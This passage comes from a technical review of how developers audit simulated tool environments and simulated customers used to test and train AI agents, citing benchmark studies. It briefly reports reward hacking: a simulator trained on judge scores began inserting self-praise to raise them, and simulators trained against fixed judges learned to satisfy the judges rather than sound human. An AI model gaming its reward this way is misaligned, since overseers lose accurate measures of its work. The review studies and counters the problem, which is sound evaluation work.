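Developers can avoid this problem by giving the simulator the clock reading or leaving unpredictable fields out of the comparison. *AgentOrch* (2026) describes a check that replays, one at a time, recorded calls from real applications in a simulated version, and standardises timestamps and generated identifiers before comparing the results. The two versions matched on 97.2% of tool executions and 99.3% of side effects.

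Checking may also be easier than predicting. Liu and colleagues tested whether models could produce the new state, not whether they could find mistakes in a proposed one. A judge that sees the code, the old state and the proposed new state can check each field, and it may well detect that the refundable balance is still $38. For a related task, Song and colleagues gave a model a tool's source code and result, along with the change in state, and had it decide whether the tool had behaved as expected.

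Omissions are harder to find this way. Among failures with three or more changes, when the real tool had added something new, such as a log entry, the models left it out 68% to 79% of the time. To notice a missing log entry, the judge has to work out from the code that there should be one, which is also what the simulator failed to do.

Developers don't need human labels to measure how accurately a judge checks a simulator's outputs. They can run the execution check on a few hundred outputs, give the judge the same outputs without the results, and calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity by comparing the two sets of verdicts. They could then use the judge on similar environments that have no runnable code, although its accuracy may differ there.

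The difficulty of simulation also depends on the environment. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that a language model simulating web environments one step at a time matched the reference state 97.1% of the time. The low scores in EnvSimBench therefore do not reliably predict the error rate of any particular simulator.

### Replaying the agent's actions

To see how errors build up over a whole task, developers can let the agent complete a task in the simulated environment and then repeat its actions in the real one. Checking single calls doesn't show this.

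In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked two simulators of ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, against the game's real code. The table shows how often the agent completed its tasks with each simulator. One was a model with an ordinary prompt, and the other could consult notes compiled from earlier games and kept a record of the current state.

| Simulator | In the simulation | Same actions in the real game |
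|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 97% | 3% |
| Notes and state record | 88% | 85% |

When the agent played the real game from the start, it succeeded 93% of the time, so the tasks weren't the problem. In one case, the agent typed a "put" command that the real game doesn't support and that had no effect there. The simulator with the ordinary prompt replied that the object was now in place, and its later replies were consistent with that. If the simulator accepted the same command in most tasks, that mistake could explain much of the collapse.

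A judge without the game's rules would probably have approved those transcripts, because they were fluent and consistent and ended in success. The agent also had a higher success rate in the far less faithful simulator, which supports Zheng and colleagues' warning against using that rate in place of an audit.

### Giving the judge the real response

Using a program to check a simulator's output against real execution works best when there is one correct answer. Two search engines can return different but equally good results, and a program that compares them word for word will treat the difference as an error. A model judge can handle such differences better, and it needs less knowledge if it can compare the simulator's output with a real response.

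The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, used this method to evaluate simulators of seven kinds of environment, including command lines, web search and phone apps. They recorded agents working in the real environments and chose 2,170 steps. At each step, the simulator predicted the response, and a judge compared it with the real one on a scale from 1 to 5 for five qualities:

- **Format:** it has the right structure.
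- **Factuality:** the facts are correct.
- **Consistency:** it agrees with itself and with earlier steps.
- **Realism:** it behaves like the real system.
- **Quality:** it is complete and no longer than necessary.

The judge applied different standards to different kinds of content. Calculation results and the contents of files the agent had just written had to match exactly. Timestamps and process numbers only had to be in the right format and range, which avoids penalising a simulator for values it can't predict. Details that existed before the agent started, such as the installed version of a program, only had to be plausible.

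That last rule would be too lenient for the refund desk. The database held the delivery date of Mara Lind's kettle before the conversation began, but a simulator could invent a date and still pass. If the shop accepts returns for only 30 days, a wrong date could change which decision is correct. Developers should give the simulator such facts in advance and require an exact match.

Three judges from different companies ranked the simulators in almost the same order, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. But Gemini 3 Flash scored them the most leniently and GPT-5.2 the most strictly.

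Even the ranking is uncertain near the top. The Qwen Team's largest trained simulator came first with 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 with 58.3. The team also wrote programs to check narrower abilities, such as returning an error when an action should fail and remembering earlier changes. On those checks, GPT-5.4 scored 72.9% and the trained simulator scored 67.1%, up from 60.0% before training. These results confirmed that training had improved the simulator, but not that it was better than GPT-5.4.

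A simulator can also learn to exploit the judge, even when the judge has a reference. When the Qwen Team used judge scores as a training reward, the simulator began to add remarks praising its own output, such as a claim that every field was correctly filled in. The team then based a tenth of the reward on program checks and gave no credit for such remarks where the content had to match exactly. A judge's prior knowledge can also override the reference, a failure that *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines.

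If the developers recorded only messages, the judge can also miss errors in stored data. It will pass a simulator that returns "Refund issued", as the real code did, even if the simulator's stored balance is wrong. To catch such errors, the recordings need to include later calls that read the balance.

### Choosing a method

When the real tool or a faithful copy of it can run, developers should use code to check the state and every part of the message that has one correct value. A model judge can handle the rest. Saban and colleagues used a judge only where their program couldn't determine whether an answer was right. On 130 borderline answers, the judge agreed with the researchers' provisional labels 79% of the time, so its share of the work should be kept small.

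If the real system is no longer available but its responses were recorded, the next best choice is a judge that can see those recordings. The same method suits results that can legitimately vary, such as search results and web pages.

When the tools never existed, as in Tang and colleagues' fully simulated environments, developers can only use a judge. The judge can still check whether the simulator follows a tool's written description and whether later results agree with earlier ones. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) describes an audit of this kind, in which a judge approved 96.0% of 26,716 simulated calls but only 88.7% of the 469 that read something an earlier call had changed. Those 469 calls made up less than 2% of the total, so they barely affected the average. Developers who rely on a judge alone should sample many more calls of this kind and report their error rate separately.

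## What a faithful simulator can still get wrong

An execution check can compare a simulated tool's output with the correct one, but there is no single correct reply for a simulated customer to give. When the agent asks the simulated Mara Lind for her order number, she can reply with just "48213" or with a cheerful paragraph containing it, and both replies are equally faithful to her scenario. If real customers mostly send just the number, an agent tested only on cheerful paragraphs has had an easier test than real customers would give it. Measuring how simulated replies differ from real ones requires data from real people.

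### People in place of the simulated customer

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in all 165 airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. Each person read the customer's instructions, chatted with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and then filled in a survey about it. Three separate groups each covered every task, which allowed comparisons between people. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

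They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 by averaging six measures of its similarity to people. Four concern behaviour and combine many small comparisons. For example, people used polite words in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o did so in 49.0%. The score for each comparison is twice the smaller figure divided by the sum of the two:

2 × 15.3 ÷ (15.3 + 49.0) = 0.48, or 48 out of 100

The fifth measure sorts the tasks into five levels of difficulty, takes the average gap in percentage points between the agent's success rate with the simulator and with people, and subtracts it from 100. The sixth compares survey answers.

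| Measure | People with each other | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style of writing | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Amount and timing of information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Questions and uncertainty | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Reactions to problems | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
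| Overall | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the 31 simulators, almost 17 points below people. Differences in writing style account for about 7 of those points, and the difference in the agent's success rate accounts for less than one. GPT-4o wrote much less like a person than DeepSeek-V3.1 did, yet the agent's success rate with it was closer to the rate with people. So an unrealistic style doesn't necessarily make the test result wrong, and the overall score is a poor guide to whether the result is right.

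The transcripts show the differences in style. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name and ZIP code. The person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same facts in a full sentence and added that it had unfortunately forgotten the order number. The simulated customer finished in three turns, while the person took eight. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

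Zhou and colleagues argue that simulators put the agent in an "easy mode" by cooperating too readily and giving too much information at once. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. It completed fewer tasks with the four models trained to imitate people than with people themselves, which the researchers attribute to those models' difficulty following complicated instructions. A success rate near or below the human one is therefore weak evidence that a simulator is realistic.

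Some of the gap may come from people misreading their instructions, since a participant who asks for the wrong item can make a good agent fail. The participants were also paid to play a part, and someone trying to recover their own $38 might be more careful or more impatient.

A model judge also helped to select the human conversations. GPT-5 scored how well each participant had played the part and answered the survey, and the researchers kept only the conversations that passed. One researcher had labelled 51 conversations by hand. GPT-5 accepted 36 of these, including 34 that the researcher had labelled acceptable, and rejected 15, including 6 that the researcher had labelled acceptable. If GPT-5 tended to reject the messiest of the acceptable conversations, those that remained make people look tidier than they are, and the real gap between human and simulated behaviour is wider than the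 measured one.

Telling a simulator to act more like a person may not help. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini a new prompt based on their findings, asking it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the overall score dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. The average error in the agent's success rate grew from 18 to 29 percentage points. The researchers tested this with one prompt and one model, so a better prompt might work, but developers would need human conversations to check whether it did.

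### Whose behaviour the simulator matches

The choice of simulator can change the result for the same agent. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a GPT-4o agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks with four different models simulating the customer. The agent completed 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap of almost 9 points between the lowest and highest rates is more than twice the largest difference *TurnFlow* found on its own scenarios. A developer who upgraded the simulator between two tests could mistake a gain of this size for an improvement in the agent.

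Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. With American customers, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks where it had failed every simulated run, but only 39.0% of the time on those where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs.

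The first of these gaps is probably exaggerated. An agent that would complete a task one time in five still has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵), so some of the "0%" tasks would have looked easier in a second set of simulated runs. That problem can't readily explain the drop from 60% to 39%. It also can't explain the differences between groups of people, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results.

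| People playing the customer | Agent's success rate | Average gap from the simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference between the two American groups remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the group with the lower figure had only 22 members. Differences between countries were not significant.

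Testing with a single simulated customer gives one success rate, which hides this variation. A faithfulness audit can't reveal it either, because Mara's scenario specifies an order number and a cracked lid but no dialect. If the shop has many customers whose English differs from the simulator's, it needs to test with some of them.

The agent also failed for different reasons with people than with simulated customers. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind, matched for difficulty. They blamed the agent alone for 22 of the simulated failures and 11 of the human ones, and the customer alone for 18 of the simulated failures and 28 of the human ones. Real customers misunderstand questions and do only part of what the agent asks. A simulator that never did either would do very well in an audit, but developers who used it would learn little about whether their agent can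 recover when a customer is confused.

### Using the simulator to rate the agent

Some developers also ask the simulated user how well the agent did. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 people's conversations with the agent and had it answer the same survey those people had answered. On a three-point question about whether the agent seemed human, GPT-5.1's average was 1.11 points higher than people's, more than half of the scale. Its average for willingness to use the agent again was also higher, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did, so lowering all its ratings to correct for leniency would make its ratings of task success worse.

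People also disagreed with τ-bench's own scoring program. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had passed. This doesn't mean that the program is usually wrong, because a customer who receives a refund that the shop's policy forbids will be satisfied even though the program should record a failure. The program can also pass a correct refusal that leaves the customer without what they wanted. A shop that cares about both policy compliance and customer satisfaction therefore has to measure them separately.

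Simulated users do better at ranking assistants than at reproducing people's scores. For *SimulatorArena* (2025), Dou, Galley and colleagues collected 909 conversations between people and nine AI assistants, about half on mathematics problems and half on writing documents. People rated each assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users, and a separate GPT-4o judge rated the assistants in the simulated conversations.

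The researchers averaged the ratings for each combination of assistant and difficulty level, or assistant and type of document, and compared how the 27 averages ranked under people's ratings and under the judge's. A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical orders, and 0 would mean no relation between them.

| Simulator | Mathematics tutoring | Document writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told to reason before replying | 0.61 | 0.55 |
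| The same, with a profile of the user | 0.77 | 0.70 |

This is good evidence that simulated users can separate strong assistants from weak ones, and the simulated conversations cost $0.09 to $0.10 each, less than 2% of the cost of the human ones. But GPT-4o, in a separate prompt, had extracted each profile from the same real conversation the simulator would then imitate. The profile could include how long the person's messages were, how they gave feedback and which concepts they struggled with. A developer with no human conversations can't write such profiles and can better judge what to expect from the correlations measured without them.

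The correlation is also weak evidence about small differences between good assistants. When Dou and colleagues used their best simulators to compare 18 assistants on document writing, 17 received average ratings between 8.82 and 9.10. People's individual ratings varied far more. Among pairs of people who wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, 42% gave ratings more than one point apart.

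### What an agent learns from an unrealistic user

Training is a harder test of a simulator, because the agent adapts to whatever the simulator does. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One copy practised with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model instructed to play a user, and another with the same model fine-tuned on messages that people had written to ChatGPT.

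In the final test, 283 people worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement. At each turn they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing user, against the untrained assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against the untrained assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
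| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against trained with the role-playing user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

People saw no clear benefit from training the assistant with the role-playing user, but the model judges that supplied the training reward gave it much higher scores afterwards. When the role-playing model was also the test user, the assistant's score from these judges rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100.

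Testing an assistant with a simulator it hadn't trained against gave a better warning. The two trained assistants scored almost the same with the role-playing user, 88.5 and 88.7, but 72.9 and 82.5 with the fine-tuned user. Suh and colleagues suggest this kind of test as a cheaper substitute for a human study. It ranked the two assistants correctly, but it still showed a 12-point gain over the untrained assistant for the one trained with the role-playing user.

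The researchers also tested the assistants on 1,024 requests from real users, each with a checklist for a good reply. Increasing the role-playing user from 14 to 32 billion parameters made no significant difference, but increasing the fine-tuned user from 7 to 32 billion raised the share of checklist items the assistants satisfied from 60.7% to 64.8%. Giving the role-playing user varied personalities and real opening messages helped, but less than fine-tuning did.

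The benefit of realism depended on the task. The two trained assistants differed most on creative writing, role play and editing, and did not differ significantly on mathematics or coding. This fits Tang and colleagues' argument that an agent can learn to call tools from unrealistic data. At the refund desk, an agent could learn to look up order 48213 from such data, but getting an impatient customer to explain the cracked lid is closer to open-ended tasks such as role play.

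### Natural users who leave things out

Choosing the more human-sounding simulator brings back the problem of faithfulness. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM-8b on the user's side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. When UserLM-8b played the user on 65 mathematics and programming tasks, a GPT-4o assistant scored 57.4%, compared with 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user.

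Naous and colleagues take the lower score as the more realistic estimate. Some of the drop may well come from realistic behaviour, since UserLM-8b varied its wording and pace much more than GPT-4o did. But UserLM-8b conveyed only 76.7% of the information in the task, against GPT-4o's 84.7%. It also added demands that weren't in the task far more often (43.8% against 1.1%). In some programming tasks, it told the assistant to avoid Python's built-in minimum and maximum functions. An assistant can't be expected to solve a mathematics problem if the user leaves out a number it needs. Comparing only the conversations in which the user conveyed the whole task and added nothing would show how much of the 17-point drop remains.

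*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (October 2026) measured both qualities on 2,000 tasks taken from real conversations. It also introduced UserLM-2.0, a simulator trained with rewards for both. A conversation counted as usable if it conveyed at least 80% of the task, ended properly, had no basic faults such as copying out the instructions, and passed as human on at least one of three automatic detectors.

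| User | Share of the task conveyed | Looked human | Usable conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, prompted | 85.8% | 4.9% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned user | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real conversations | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

The simulator that trained the better assistant in Suh and colleagues' study conveyed less of the task than any of the six prompted models in this comparison, which conveyed 77% to 86% of it. An auditor who measured only faithfulness would probably have rejected it in favour of a role-playing model. That would have been a mistake for open-ended writing, but it might be right for a refund test with one correct outcome, because a simulated customer who leaves out the order number or the fault can make the test meaningless.

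UserLM-2.0 shows that one simulator can improve on both measures, though the pass mark for looking human was lenient. A detector trained specifically to recognise UserLM-2.0 gave the simulator's conversations an average probability of 9.4% of being real. Real conversations averaged 96.4% across the detectors for all the simulators. UserLM-2.0 was also trained on chatbot conversations, where users aren't returning orders or checking accounts, so its results may not carry over to customer service.

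Unfaithful simulators can also inflate an agent's score. Zheng and colleagues found that even with their own simulation method, 33.6% of the agent's successes came from conversations in which the simulator broke at least one ARGUS criterion, compared with 48.1% to 60.6% for the five other methods. They suggest scoring agents only on conversations without simulator errors. This removes many undeserved passes, but simulators have more chances to make errors in long tasks, so the remaining conversations will tend to be easier. Developers who use this filter should report how many conversations remain for each task.

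On the airline tasks, Zheng and colleagues' method raised the simulator's behaviour score with all six models they tried, while the agent's success rate fell with four of them and rose slightly with two. These results don't show which success rate is closest to what the agent would achieve with real travellers, because a simulated customer could meet the ARGUS criteria by following every instruction while writing in a way no traveller would.

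### Testing for realism

The most direct test is whether a judge can tell simulated conversations from real ones. Dou and colleagues showed GPT-4o one of each and asked which had the real user, then repeated the question with the order swapped. The judge would score 50% if the simulator were perfect, but also if the judge were bad at the task. Developers should therefore first confirm that it can recognise a simulator that people find obviously artificial.

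Language models are a doubtful choice for this job. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* compared several ways of rewarding a simulator during training for sounding natural. The table shows the share of the simulator's conversations that looked human after training.

| Reward for sounding natural | Conversations that looked human |
|---|---|
| None | 42.0% |
| Language-model judge, rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% |
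| Language-model judge, choosing between real and simulated | 24.5% |
| Trained detector, never updated | 11.3% |
| Trained detector, updated every 25 training steps | 71.8% |

Using either language-model judge as a training reward made the simulator look less human than using no reward, because the simulator learned to satisfy the judge. Using a fixed detector as the reward gave even worse results, so the problem isn't limited to language-model judges. A judge that fails as a training reward may still be useful for measuring a simulator that wasn't trained against it, but its score needs checking against another test.

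A trained detector is a small model that learns from labelled examples of real and simulated conversations. The detectors in that study read only the user's messages, because differences between the assistants' replies would have revealed which conversations were simulated. The researchers also needed separate conversations to train the simulator, train the detector and run the final test. Following Naous and colleagues, they split the data by user so that a simulator couldn't do well by memorising how particular people write.

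Developers with real conversations can also compare simple statistics for real and simulated users. Real users had conveyed 56% of their task by the end of their first message, while two prompted models had conveyed 70% to 77%. Real users needed a median of 34 words for each piece of information, compared with 83 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59 for UserLM-2.0. Developers can see from these figures what to fix, which they can't see from a detector's score. But a simulator's averages can match those of real users even when none of its conversations is realistic. A simulator that wrote one-word messages half the time and long paragraphs the other half could have the right average length.

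Most real conversations also come from assistants that work reasonably well, so they don't show how people react to a bad one. *ConvApparel*, a dataset of conversations about shopping for clothes, therefore includes a deliberately bad agent. The idea is to have people and simulators talk to both a good agent and the bad one, then check whether the simulator's behaviour changes as people's does. At the refund desk, a bad agent might ask for the order number three times. If real customers become curt or leave but the simulated Mara politely repeats "48213", agents that annoy people will score too well in simulation.

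Naous and colleagues used unhelpful replies in a similar way. Their simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer its own question about 61% of the time, compared with about 6% for UserLM-8b. This weakness might never appear in an ordinary conversation with a competent assistant.

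When the user only chooses among options, a program can compare the simulator's choices with people's. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, did this for a system that helps people without technical knowledge specify a website by selecting or ranking options. They chose the large model DeepSeek R1 as the simulated user partly because Claude and GPT-5 didn't answer "don't know" or "don't care" when playing a non-expert. They also fine-tuned their own simulator to make training more efficient.

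On a test set of 272 questions, two people gave the same answer 72.2% of the time. The fine-tuned simulator matched people on 70.7% and the larger DeepSeek R1 on 67.7%. That lead is about eight answers at most and could easily be chance. The fine-tuned simulator is also further from human performance than the figures suggest. The researchers scored the simulators against the answers on which people had agreed, and another person would probably match those more than 72.2% of the time.

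These tests can't replace a trial with people when the claim is about real users, but the trial can be small. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents on the full set of simulated tasks, then having people complete a selection that covers every domain and includes easy and hard tasks. The developers can then report whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with the simulator. For the refund desk, that could mean running two agents on 30 scenarios with the simulator and again with 30 people who have never seen its transcripts. A sample of that size could reveal a large reversal, but it couldn't show which agent is better if they differ by only a few percentage points.
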